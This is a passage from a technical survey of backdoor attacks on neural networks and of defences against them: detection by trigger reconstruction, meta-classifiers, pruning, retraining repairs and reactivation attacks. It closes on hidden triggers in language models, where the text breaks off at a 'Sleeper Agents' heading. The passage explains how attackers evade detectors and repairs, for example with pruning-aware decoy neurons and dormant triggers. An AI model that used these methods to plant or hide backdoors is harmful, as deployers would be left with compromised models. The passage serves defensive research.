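*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) wrongly states that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. In a normal distribution, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the centre, but the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are and how many labels the defender tests. If the norms were normally distributed, about 2.3% would fall below the cut-off by chance, or about 29 labels in a network with 1,283.

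The original experiments covered six backdoored networks. Four were trained on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and two collections of faces, and their trigger was a white square in one corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. The other two recognised faces and came from an earlier attack in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. All six networks scored above 3, and all their clean counterparts scored below 2. However, in the network that recognised 1,283 people, the test flagged 23 clean labels as well as the real target.

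For the white squares, the search recovered a patch in the right corner, usually a little smaller than the original. The square on the digit images had a norm of 16, and its reconstruction had a norm of 12. For the neuron-exciting attack, the reconstructions no longer resembled the original triggers. One of these triggers had a norm of 3,481, while the search found a pattern elsewhere in the image with a norm of 311. All the reconstructed patterns worked on more than 97.5% of images, so the search finds the smallest trigger that works, which may not be the attacker's.

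This difference can weaken defences that reuse the reconstructed trigger. Bolun Wang's team built a filter that rejects inputs if they strongly activate the same neurons as the reconstruction. When set to reject 5% of clean images, it missed less than 1.63% of the images with white squares, but 4.3% and 28.5% of the triggered images in the other two networks.

The search took 14.6 seconds per label on the team's graphics card, or 5.2 hours for the network with 1,283 labels. The target label usually stands out after about ten steps, so the team stopped most searches early and cut the total to 1.3 hours. They estimated that searching every label in full could take up to 17 days for larger networks.

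### Triggers that the search misses

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, works on images of any class, targets only one or a few labels, and can be described by one fixed mask and pattern. An attacker can break any of these assumptions.

Bolun Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on 32-by-32-pixel images of German traffic signs to find the largest trigger this method could detect. Beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the norm of the trigger reconstructed for the target label could no longer be distinguished from the norms for clean labels. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits but 39% for the network that recognised 1,283 people's faces. With more labels, it takes a larger change to move inputs to a clean label, so a larger trigger still looks small by comparison.

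A trigger can have a large mask without being conspicuous. A drawing blended over a whole 32-by-32 image at 20% opacity has a norm of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205. An opaque white 14-by-14 square has a slightly smaller norm, 196, but it covers about a fifth of the image, and people would notice it on a sign. The index can still expose the blended trigger's backdoor if the search finds a small part of the drawing that works by itself.

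Attacking many labels also defeats the comparison. Suppose three of the five labels in the earlier example had triggers, so that the norms were 20, 20, 25, 100 and 105. The median would be 25 and the MAD 5, and the two smallest norms would score only 0.7. The clean labels would be the outliers, but the defender ignores unusually large norms. In the traffic-sign network, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own triggers. The searches still worked, and a person could have recognised the recovered patches.

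The index is useless with only two labels. The median lies halfway between the two norms, so both are equally far from it and each scores 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of them is.

In an all-to-all attack, such as the one by Gu and colleagues on handwritten digits, the same trigger sends each class to a different label. No single label attracts all the triggered images, so a search for such a label fails. It fails for source-specific triggers too. The defender can instead search every pair of source and target classes. Neural Cleanse tested this successfully on a model with a backdoor planted for one pair of digits. But 1,283 labels make more than 1.6 million pairs, which would take about nine months to search at 14.6 seconds each. Neural Cleanse suggests a divide-and-conquer search to reduce the time, but leaves its evaluation to future work.

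A search over pairs still fails against some triggers. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023), it exposed the backdoored pairs under every attack except an all-to-all patch and the two attacks that used WaNet's warp. With the warp, clean and backdoored pairs both had small reconstructed triggers, so their size could not be used to tell the pairs apart. A warp also doesn't fit the formula for τ, because it moves pixels. The right colour for each position therefore depends on the image, whereas Δ is the same for every image.

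The search can also raise false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10 network in which Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect trigger for the class "airplane", although nobody had poisoned that class. The pattern simply looked like an airplane. In other cases, the search gets stuck on a solution that no small adjustment improves, and misses even an ordinary patch. The proposed remedy is to repair a copy of the model and use it to guide the search. A pattern that works on both versions probably exploits a general weakness, while one that works only on the original is more likely to be a planted trigger.

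### Searching beyond pixels

Several later methods keep the formula of Neural Cleanse and improve the search. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, changed the formula itself. They note that a trigger that looks complicated in pixels may be a simple mask and pattern after some transformation φ of the image:

τ(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·Δ).

For a sticker, φ does nothing and the formula reduces to the old one. For a colour filter or a warp, φ would convert the image into a form where the change is simple, and φ⁻¹ would convert it back. The defender doesn't know φ, so UNICORN trains one neural network to approximate φ and another to approximate φ⁻¹, while searching for m and Δ.

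With this much freedom, two neural networks can turn almost any picture into something that the model classifies as a bird, so UNICORN restricts the search. Converting an image and then converting it back must nearly reproduce the original. The mask may cover at most 10% of the transformed space, and the altered image must still look similar to the clean one.

UNICORN's last restriction is that the trigger must control the label through about a tenth of the model's activations, regardless of the others. This is based on an experiment in which Zhenting Wang and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, kept the part of the activations most affected by the trigger, and replaced the rest with activations from other clean images. The network still gave the target label 95.32% of the time. Without this restriction, the average success rate of UNICORN's reconstructed triggers on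 one network fell from 94.25% to 64.56%.

The detection test involved training 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for each of three triggers, plus 20 clean networks. The other methods in the table all search for pixel patterns.

| Method | Patch found (of 20) | Colour filter found (of 20) | Warp found (of 20) | False alarms (of 20 clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 19 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| K-arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
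| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| UNICORN | 19 | 20 | 18 | 1 |

UNICORN does better only on the filter and warp triggers. On patches, K-arm made no mistakes and UNICORN made two. Adding the activation requirement to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy against the filter only from 52.5% to 55.0%, so most of the gain must come from searching beyond pixels.

UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse and has more settings to choose, some of which are guesses about the trigger. Reducing the largest permitted mask from 10% to 1% of the space lowered the similarity between the activations caused by the real and reconstructed patches from 0.88 to 0.46.

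An attacker might also be able to exploit the requirement about activations. UNICORN looks for a trigger that works regardless of the rest of the picture, but the adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues make a network use the trigger and the rest of the picture together.

The search does not always need labels. Some companies share an encoder, a network that turns images into representations that others use to build classifiers. For one attack on such encoders, UNICORN searched for a pattern that made images resemble a single example of the target class. In classifiers built on the encoder, the reconstructed triggers worked 97.01% of the time on average, compared with 97.87% for the real ones. Text needs a different search because a defender can't adjust a word in small steps, as they can a pixel.

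### Judging a model without finding its trigger

A defender can also treat detection as an ordinary classification problem in which the examples are whole networks. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), in which the defender trains many small "shadow" models for the same task as the suspect model. Some are clean, and the others have backdoors with randomly drawn triggers and targets. The researchers call this sampling jumbo learning and use it because the defender doesn't know which attack to expect.

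The defender then feeds the same k inputs, or queries, to every shadow model and records the output probabilities. With ten queries and ten classes, each model becomes a list of 100 numbers. A further network g, the meta-classifier, learns to tell from this list whether the model has a backdoor. The defender optimises the queries q_1 to q_k together with g, because some inputs reveal more than others:

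minimise Σ L(g(f_i(q_1), …, f_i(q_k)), b_i) over g and q_1, …, q_k,

where f_i is the i-th shadow model and b_i records whether it has a backdoor. To test a suspect model, the defender sends it the finished queries and passes the answers to g. This needs only query access, although the service must return probabilities and not just a label.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on images, speech, tables and text. With ten queries and clean data equal to 2% of the original training set, its average AUC was 97%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. Because the method doesn't compare labels with each other, it can handle large triggers, all-to-all attacks and networks with only two classes. To resist attackers who know the whole system, the defender can use a version that picks part of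 the detector at random when testing a model and retrains the rest to fit. Against these attackers, this version still had an AUC of around 90%.

The meta-classifier can only learn from the backdoors in its shadow models, so the paper's claim that the method makes no assumptions about the attack is too strong. The meta-classifier recognised some attacks that were not in the shadow models, but it could still miss a backdoor that affects the outputs in a new way. The defender also has to train hundreds of models for each new task.

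Weight analysis runs no inputs through the model. A backdoor has to push many different images towards one label, so it may leave some weights unusually large or alter their overall distribution. To recognise these changes, the defender needs a reference set of models already known to be clean or backdoored. Comparing weights directly is difficult because two neurons in a layer can be swapped, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. Researchers have therefore tried summary statistics of the weights, linear classifiers, and learned features that are meant to ignore irrelevant differences.

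Much of this work took place in TrojAI, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. The programme started in 2020 and concentrated on finished models. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares the two main approaches that emerged.

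The evaluators found that weight analysis was fast, needed little computing, and worked best on small models when a reference set was available. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to be statistically significant. Trigger inversion required far more computing, but they judged it "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. This is stronger evidence for trigger inversion than its inventors' own tests, because the evaluators kept the test models hidden. Detectors built for one kind of model often failed on another, and adapting a technique from images to text took substantial work. The evaluators consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models, because the number of possible text inputs is so large and a trigger can be as subtle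 as the context of a conversation.

The programme also found that models often develop "natural trojans", which nobody planted. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. The airplane pattern in *Pick your Poison* seems to be a related case. A small reconstructed trigger therefore shows that a model has a shortcut, but not that someone put it there. Bolun Wang and colleagues had already argued that their false alarms were useful, because the flagged labels were easier to attack than the others. This is reasonable for an owner who wants a safe model, but an investigator who wants to know whether a supplier is dishonest needs more evidence.

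### A backdoor that stays dormant until customisation

Defenders who test a finished model also assume that the backdoor works in the form they test. Many companies download a large general-purpose network, called a backbone, and adapt it to their own task. One efficient way is visual prompt learning, in which the company leaves the weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to put around every image. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that activates only when both this learned border and the attacker's trigger are present.

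Before customisation, the networks assigned 0.10% of images with the trigger to the target label, the same share as a clean network and no better than chance among 1,000 classes. After the researchers customised the networks for CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time on two of the three types they tested. They made a targeted and an untargeted version of each type and examined the six models with published defences.

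Three of the defences are detectors: Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find ones that push the output towards a single label, then tries to reconstruct a trigger from them. It rated all six models clean. The table gives the results for Neural Cleanse and MNTD. For MNTD, the researchers trained 400 shadow models and 50 meta-classifiers, and counted how many of the 50 flagged each model.

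| Network | Attack | Neural Cleanse index (threshold 2) | MNTD classifiers that flagged the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Targeted | 1.13 | 2% |
| ResNet18 | Untargeted | 1.28 | 6% |
| ResNet50 | Targeted | 1.37 | 2% |
| ResNet50 | Untargeted | 1.37 | 40% |
| BiT-M-RN50 | Targeted | 1.03 | 98% |
| BiT-M-RN50 | Untargeted | 1.45 | 100% |

Neural Cleanse missed all six backdoored models. MNTD caught both BiT models and mostly missed the others. Its BiT result would be more informative alongside a score for a clean BiT model, because a detector that flags every BiT model would also score 100% on the backdoored ones.

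It is less clear why the detectors failed. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the clean results to the backdoor's dormancy, assuming the scans came before customisation. Yang and colleagues also cite dormancy, but they ran these three detectors on the customised models, in which the trigger works. For the untargeted attack, a simpler explanation is that it sends each class to the next one, and Neural Cleanse was not designed to find such all-to-all triggers.

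The targeted attack is harder to explain, because its trigger is a small square, the kind Neural Cleanse usually finds. The anomaly index compares labels only with each other, so a low value could mean that the search missed the trigger, or that the customised network was so easy to fool that every label had an equally small trigger. The norm of each label's reconstructed trigger would show which explanation is right.

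The other three defences try to remove a backdoor, and the researchers applied them to the backbone before customisation. NAD retrains a suspect network on clean data, guided by a second network. On the targeted ResNet50 model, it left the attack success rate at 99.10% and lowered accuracy on the customised task from 91.04% to 81.72%. The researchers tested CLP and D-BR on the targeted ResNet18 model. CLP suppressed the backdoor but reduced accuracy from 77.52% to 52.10%, while D-BR reduced accuracy to 13.94% without removing the backdoor.

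For the attack to work, the attacker needs a rough idea of the customer's task, and the customer has to follow the supplier's advice on matching the network's old classes to the new ones. When the researchers prepared the backdoor with photographs of faces and the customer's task was CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 79.26% of the time, but accuracy was only 11.50%, so the customer would have had no reason to keep the model. According to Help Net Security, security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

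## Fine-pruning and other ways to repair a model

A customer who suspects a backdoor may still want to keep the model, because training a replacement takes far more data and computing than most customers have. Repair methods change the trained network so that the trigger stops working, usually using a small set of clean examples. The defender needs a way to distinguish the neurons involved in the backdoor from those the network uses for its normal task, but doesn't have to know the trigger. The methods differ mainly in the signal they use to distinguish these neurons.

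### Fine-pruning

Gu and colleagues had found neurons that fired only when a sign carried the sticker. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) concluded from this that a backdoor occupies spare capacity in the network, which a defender could remove with little other harm. The method has four steps.

1. Run clean examples through the network and record the mean activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. (A "neuron" here is one whole output channel of the layer.)
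2. Remove the neuron with the lowest mean activation and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Repeat until clean accuracy falls below a limit set in advance.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network, which means training it briefly on the clean examples at a low learning rate.

The table shows why the first three steps can work, and how an attacker can defeat them. The activations are invented.

| Neuron | Clean inputs, either attack | Triggered inputs, ordinary attack | Triggered inputs, pruning-aware attack |
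|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| D | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| E | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The defender sees only the activations on clean inputs. Under the ordinary attack, removing A changes nothing, and removing B disables the backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Removing C lowers clean accuracy, so the defender stops there. Liu and colleagues saw the same three phases in real networks, although they had to remove between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons before the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply.

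"Fine-Pruning" tested pruning against three attacks. The first was Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack on face recognition. The second used a noise pattern to make a speech network classify each spoken digit as the next one up. The third was the untargeted sticker attack on American traffic signs. When the defender stopped pruning after a 4% drop in clean accuracy, the attack success rate fell to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for signs.

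An attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in neurons that the network also uses for clean inputs. Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attacker first trains a clean network and removes its dormant neurons. The attacker then trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the remaining neurons have to handle both clean and triggered inputs. Finally, the attacker puts the removed neurons back as decoys, with their biases lowered to keep them dormant. In the table, the defender removes A and B as before, but the backdoor now works by raising C and suppressing D, and removing either of those makes the network worse on clean inputs. In the face experiment, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time the backdoor began to fail. For speech, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% under the ordinary attack.

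This is why fine-pruning adds fine-tuning. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on some training example. Neurons like B hardly respond to clean inputs, so fine-tuning on clean data should leave an ordinary backdoor mostly unchanged. The pruning-aware attacker loses this protection by moving the backdoor into C and D, which clean inputs activate. Pruning should therefore work against the ordinary attack, and fine-tuning against the pruning-aware one.

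Each cell in the next table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
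| Signs, ordinary | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
| Signs, pruning-aware | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

Because the traffic-sign attack is untargeted, Liu and colleagues define its ASR as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on stickered signs to accuracy on clean ones. The repaired network had an ASR of 28.8% and a clean accuracy of 87.3%, so it still classified about 62% of stickered signs correctly.

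The results only partly fit the explanation. Fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary face backdoor, although the relevant neurons should have been dormant on clean faces. Liu and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against the pruning-aware attacker is true for faces but not for speech. For speech, the attack success rate was 52.0% after fine-tuning and 0% after fine-pruning, even though pruning should have removed only decoys.

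Later tests of fine-pruning gave very different results, even against the simple BadNets patch on CIFAR-10. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, found that it cut ASR to 5.34% on a ResNet-18 network, using 1% of the training data as clean examples. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, tested it on a different network, WRN-16-1, with 5% of the data, and ASR stayed at 99.73%. They suspect that the last convolutional layer of WRN-16-1 has so few neurons that the same ones handle both clean and malicious behaviour. If so, pruning can fail on a small network for the same reason it fails against the pruning-aware attack, even if the attacker did nothing to evade it.

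### Better ways to choose what to prune

Wu and Wang's Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) ranks neurons by their sensitivity to small changes in their own weights and biases. Suppose that on a typical clean image the weighted inputs to neuron B add up to 1.0 and its bias is −0.9, giving an activation of 0.1. Raising the weights by 20% and shrinking the bias by 20% increases the activation to 1.2 − 0.72 = 0.48, almost five times as much. If neuron C has the same total weighted input but a bias of −0.1, the same changes raise its activation only from 0.9 to 1.12. A small disturbance can therefore activate a dormant backdoor neuron without any trigger.

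Wu and Wang tested whole networks by searching for the changes, within a fixed percentage, that most reduced accuracy on clean images. Backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean one under changes of the same size, and they gave most of the misclassified images the attacker's target label.

To turn this into a repair, ANP gives every neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights w, and chooses the masks to

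minimise α·L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α)·max L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b).

Here b stands for the biases, ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by a factor specific to that neuron, and the maximum is over all disturbances δ and ξ between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst disturbance. The defender then deletes the neurons whose masks are below a threshold. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so the method has few values to learn and needs little data. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and no fine-tuning, it cut the average ASR over six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.47 points.

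Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) uses no data at all. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A trigger is a small change to an image with a large effect, so Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, expect the channels that detect it to have unusually high constants. Computing these exactly is hard, but an upper limit follows from the weights. It is the product of a term for the channel's own weights and a term for each earlier layer. All channels in a layer share the earlier terms, so the defender has to compare only σ_k, the most that the weights of channel k can stretch an input. The rule is to delete channel k if

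σ_k > μ + u·s,

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of σ within the layer. With a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and u = 3, the defender deletes every channel above 1.6.

Pruning a CIFAR-10 network with CLP took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Averaged over seven attacks, ASR fell from 98.72% to 2.81% and clean accuracy from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89%. The *Defenses* page in the documentation for BackdoorMBTI, a software toolkit, lists the model as CLP's only input and the method as available for images, text and sound.

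CLP's threshold, u, is a weak point. Zheng and colleagues set it to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, and found that a value of about 9 was best for the VGG-16 network but did not work for other designs. A defender without data can't measure how a given threshold affects accuracy, and the loss of accuracy can be severe, as Yang and colleagues found with their dormant backdoor. An attacker who controls training could probably also penalise large channel weights, which would remove the signal CLP depends on.

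### Retraining against the backdoor

Other methods keep all the neurons and try to make fine-tuning more effective. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), by Li and colleagues, begins with ordinary fine-tuning of a copy of the suspect network on clean data. The copy becomes the teacher and the original network the student. At several depths, the defender squares the activations of all channels and adds them up at each position in the image, which gives an attention map of where the network responds most strongly. The student then trains on the clean data to

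minimise L(f(x), y) + β Σ ‖A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖‖,

where A_T and A_S are the attention maps of teacher and student at the same depth. A backdoored network tends to respond strongly to the trigger's position, and the second term makes the student's responses more like those of the partly repaired teacher.

Using 5% of the training data, Li and colleagues reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. Fine-tuning alone, which is how the teacher is made, left an ASR of 37.36%, so the student had a weaker backdoor than networks like its teacher. However, they chose a different β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also matches the relations between a network's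 attention maps. It reports ASR reductions of up to 94.85% relative to NAD, though this is the best case among its experiments.

I-BAU works on the trigger instead of the neurons. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, state the repair as a contest between a perturbation δ and the network's weights θ:

minimise over θ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i).

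I-BAU's inner step searches for a single perturbation δ, no larger than C, that causes as many mistakes as possible when added to every clean image. The outer step retrains the network to label the perturbed images correctly. Ordinary adversarial training differs in giving each image its own perturbation. Neural Cleanse also looks for a universal pattern, but it searches one label at a time and retrains afterwards. I-BAU doesn't have to guess the target label, so it can handle attacks with many targets.

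Simply alternating the two steps gave erratic results over 20 runs, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. I-BAU estimates this effect and includes it in the gradient for the weights, the "implicit hypergradient" of the title. With 5,000 clean images, it reduced ASR on CIFAR-10 to between 3.42% and 18.30% across eight attacks, where random guessing gives 10%. In the same tests, fine-pruning succeeded against only one of the eight. With 100 clean images, I-BAU reduced the ASR of one attack from 99.96% to 4.00%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%.

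In the same experiments, Zeng and colleagues tested NAD on German traffic signs, where it reduced clean accuracy from about 97% to between 10% and 48%. They blame NAD's standard preparation of the training images, which includes random mirroring. Mirroring a photo of a frog does no harm, but it can change the meaning of a traffic sign. The fault is more in this preparation than in the idea of using a teacher model, but a customer who followed the published procedure would have ruined the model.

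I-BAU's formula assumes that the attacker adds the trigger to an image and that the trigger's size is limited. The size limit, C, matters little in practice, because setting it generously had no noticeable effect on clean accuracy. Warps don't fit the assumption that the trigger is added, but I-BAU still removed WaNet's warp-based backdoor in two later comparisons by other teams, with an ASR below 1% in both.

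FT-SAM changes how fine-tuning updates a network's weights. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) first examined why plain fine-tuning often fails. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor for 100 epochs on 5% of the training data, and ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The network already classified the clean images well, so the gradients were tiny and the weights barely changed. The gradients were also no larger for neurons related to the backdoor than for others.

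They also noticed that backdoor-related neurons tend to have large weights. FT-SAM therefore looks for a flat minimum, a set of weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change somewhat:

minimise over w the maximum over ε of L(w + ε).

In each training step of FT-SAM, the defender temporarily moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Larger weights are allowed to move further, and to a first approximation the disturbance to weight w_i is proportional to w_i² times its gradient. If two weights have equal gradients but sizes of 2.0 and 0.1, the larger one moves 400 times as far. Large weights therefore come under the most pressure to change, and the trained network depends less on a few dominant neurons. ANP also disturbs weights to expose a backdoor, but it deletes the sensitive neurons,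 while FT-SAM retrains them.

FT-SAM reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the Blended backdoor to 4.91%. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average ASR from 95.71% to 2.47%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 91.24% to 92.10%. I-BAU came closest to these results, with an ASR of 5.73% and a clean accuracy of 88.19%. Plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 38.81%.

### CL-Guard and the problem of rivals' settings

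*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) selects neurons to keep rather than neurons to remove. It traces each prediction backwards through the network to score how much every neuron contributed, then combines each neuron's scores across images into scores for each class and for the whole model. The highest-scoring 60% of neurons form a critical set. This set should rarely include backdoor neurons, because all the images used for scoring are clean.

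The defender next trains the network with the other neurons masked, which strengthens the critical ones and weakens the link between the trigger and the target label. This step alone damages accuracy, so a second stage trains a sparse network and a full one together. They share the layers that extract features but have separate output layers, and each learns partly from the other's predictions. The defender keeps the sparse network.

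Xiao and colleagues report a 21.23% improvement over FT-SAM on their own combined score, the Security Effectiveness Index. The index subtracts any loss of clean accuracy from the drop in ASR and divides the result by the original ASR. For the BadNets patch on Tiny ImageNet, ASR fell from 99.96% to 0.13% and accuracy from 56.66% to 52.50%, which gives

(99.83 − 4.16)/99.96 = 95.7%.

This index scores damaged models too highly when their accuracy was low before the repair. A repair that left the same network guessing at random among the 200 classes would still score about 43%.

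The gain also varies widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, CL-Guard left an average ASR of 2.58% and FT-SAM 8.04%, but FT-SAM had the better index for six of the eleven attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM reduced ASR to below 1% for five attacks but left between 35% and 90% for the other four, while CL-Guard never left more than 6.65%. So CL-Guard's advantage comes from a few attacks, mostly on Tiny ImageNet, the harder dataset, where it looks substantial. CL-Guard's clean accuracy there was about 4.7 points below that of the unrepaired networks.

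FT-SAM's results also depend on who runs it. For the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, Zhu, Wei and colleagues reported an ASR of 4.91% after repair. Xiao and colleagues measured 18.17% on the same type of network, even with twice as much clean data. The differences for ANP are much larger. Its average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 1.2% in Wu and Wang's own test with 1% of the training data, 30.12% when Zhu, Wei and colleagues ran it with 5%, and 81.48% when Xiao and colleagues ran it with 10%. The sets of attacks differed, but more clean data should have helped. Zheng and colleagues remark that ANP needs careful tuning for each attack, and Xiao and colleagues ran every rival method at a benchmark's default settings. A defender who doesn't know the attack would also have to rely on defaults, so the poorer figures may be more realistic for a customer.

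### Erased or only silenced

All these results measure how often the original trigger still works. A repair could pass that test by breaking one link between the trigger and the target label while leaving the rest of the backdoor in place. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) argue in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* that repairs usually do this.

Their evidence begins with a measure called the backdoor existence coefficient. They take a backdoored network A, the repaired version D, and a clean network C. In each layer, they pick the neurons that respond most to the trigger in A and compare how these neurons respond to triggered images in the three networks. If S_DA is the similarity between D and A, and the other terms follow the same pattern, the coefficient is the average over all layers of

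(S_DA − S_CA)/(S_AA − S_CA).

The coefficient equals 1 for the original backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. If a layer has S_DA = 0.8, S_CA = 0.3 and S_AA = 1, its value is (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. In the paper's experiments, the coefficient stayed high in repaired networks whose attack success rate had fallen almost to zero.

A high coefficient shows that the repaired network still processes triggered images much as the backdoored one did, but not that an attacker can use this. They therefore tried to reactivate the backdoor. The attacker can't change the repaired network, so the attack looks for a small change Δ to the original trigger that restores the target label for all images:

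minimise Σ L(f(x with trigger ξ + Δ), y_t), with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ.

An attacker who has the repaired weights can solve this with gradients, and one who can only submit inputs and read the output scores can use random search. A third version needs few or no queries to the customer's network. The attacker applies published repair methods to the original backdoored model, finds a Δ that works on the repaired models, and hopes it also works on the customer's copy. A dishonest supplier already has everything needed for this. Zhu, Liang and Wu report that the attacks succeeded in tests covering nine backdoor attacks and eight defences, on image classifiers and CLIP.

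The reactivation evidence doesn't by itself show that the old backdoor survived, because attackers can also find small universal perturbations that fool clean networks. A modified trigger might exploit the same ordinary weakness. Its success counts as evidence of a surviving backdoor only if it works much better than an equally large perturbation does on a clean network. The coefficient avoids this problem because it uses a clean network as its zero point, but a customer can't compute it without the trigger and a clean network, and has neither.

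*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) similarly concludes that a low ASR after repair doesn't mean the backdoor's features are gone. It proposes measuring "post-purification robustness", or how well a repaired model resists attempts to restore the backdoor. One test, the Retuning Attack, uses further training to try to restore it, and another needs only queries to the repaired model. The first matters because customers often fine-tune a repaired model again for their own tasks.

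The CL-Guard paper says the method prevents reactivation of the backdoor, but its main experiments use only the original triggers. CL-Guard and FT-SAM both need testing against attackers who adjust the trigger after the repair.

Liu and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem in 2018. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker supplied, and an attacker might be able to choose weights from which training on clean data leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must remove the backdoor, because the defender is then in effect training from scratch. They left open how much noise that would take, and therefore how much repairing the model would still save over training a new one.

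## Hidden triggers in language models

A defender searching an image classifier for a trigger can adjust pixels in small steps and test each label in turn. Neither is possible with a language model that writes free text. Such a model reads and writes tokens (words or pieces of words). A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token phrases, far too many to try.

A language model's open-ended output is a harder problem. A backdoored model might insult the user, praise a politician, write insecure code or explain how to make a poison, and it could do each of these in countless ways. The defender therefore has to guess what kind of harm the attacker wanted before looking for the trigger.

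Triggers can also take forms other than words. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes how attackers on text classifiers moved from inserted words and phrases to writing styles and sentence structures, which leave no odd word for a filter to find. *Lethe* (2025) also covers triggers that consist of a topic, and triggers split between several parts of a prompt, which work only when every part is present. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor, much as customisation did for BadBone.

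Text triggers are often less exact than the attacker intended, which helps defenders somewhat. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that models still gave harmful answers when the planted trigger words were replaced with others.

### Sleeper Agents

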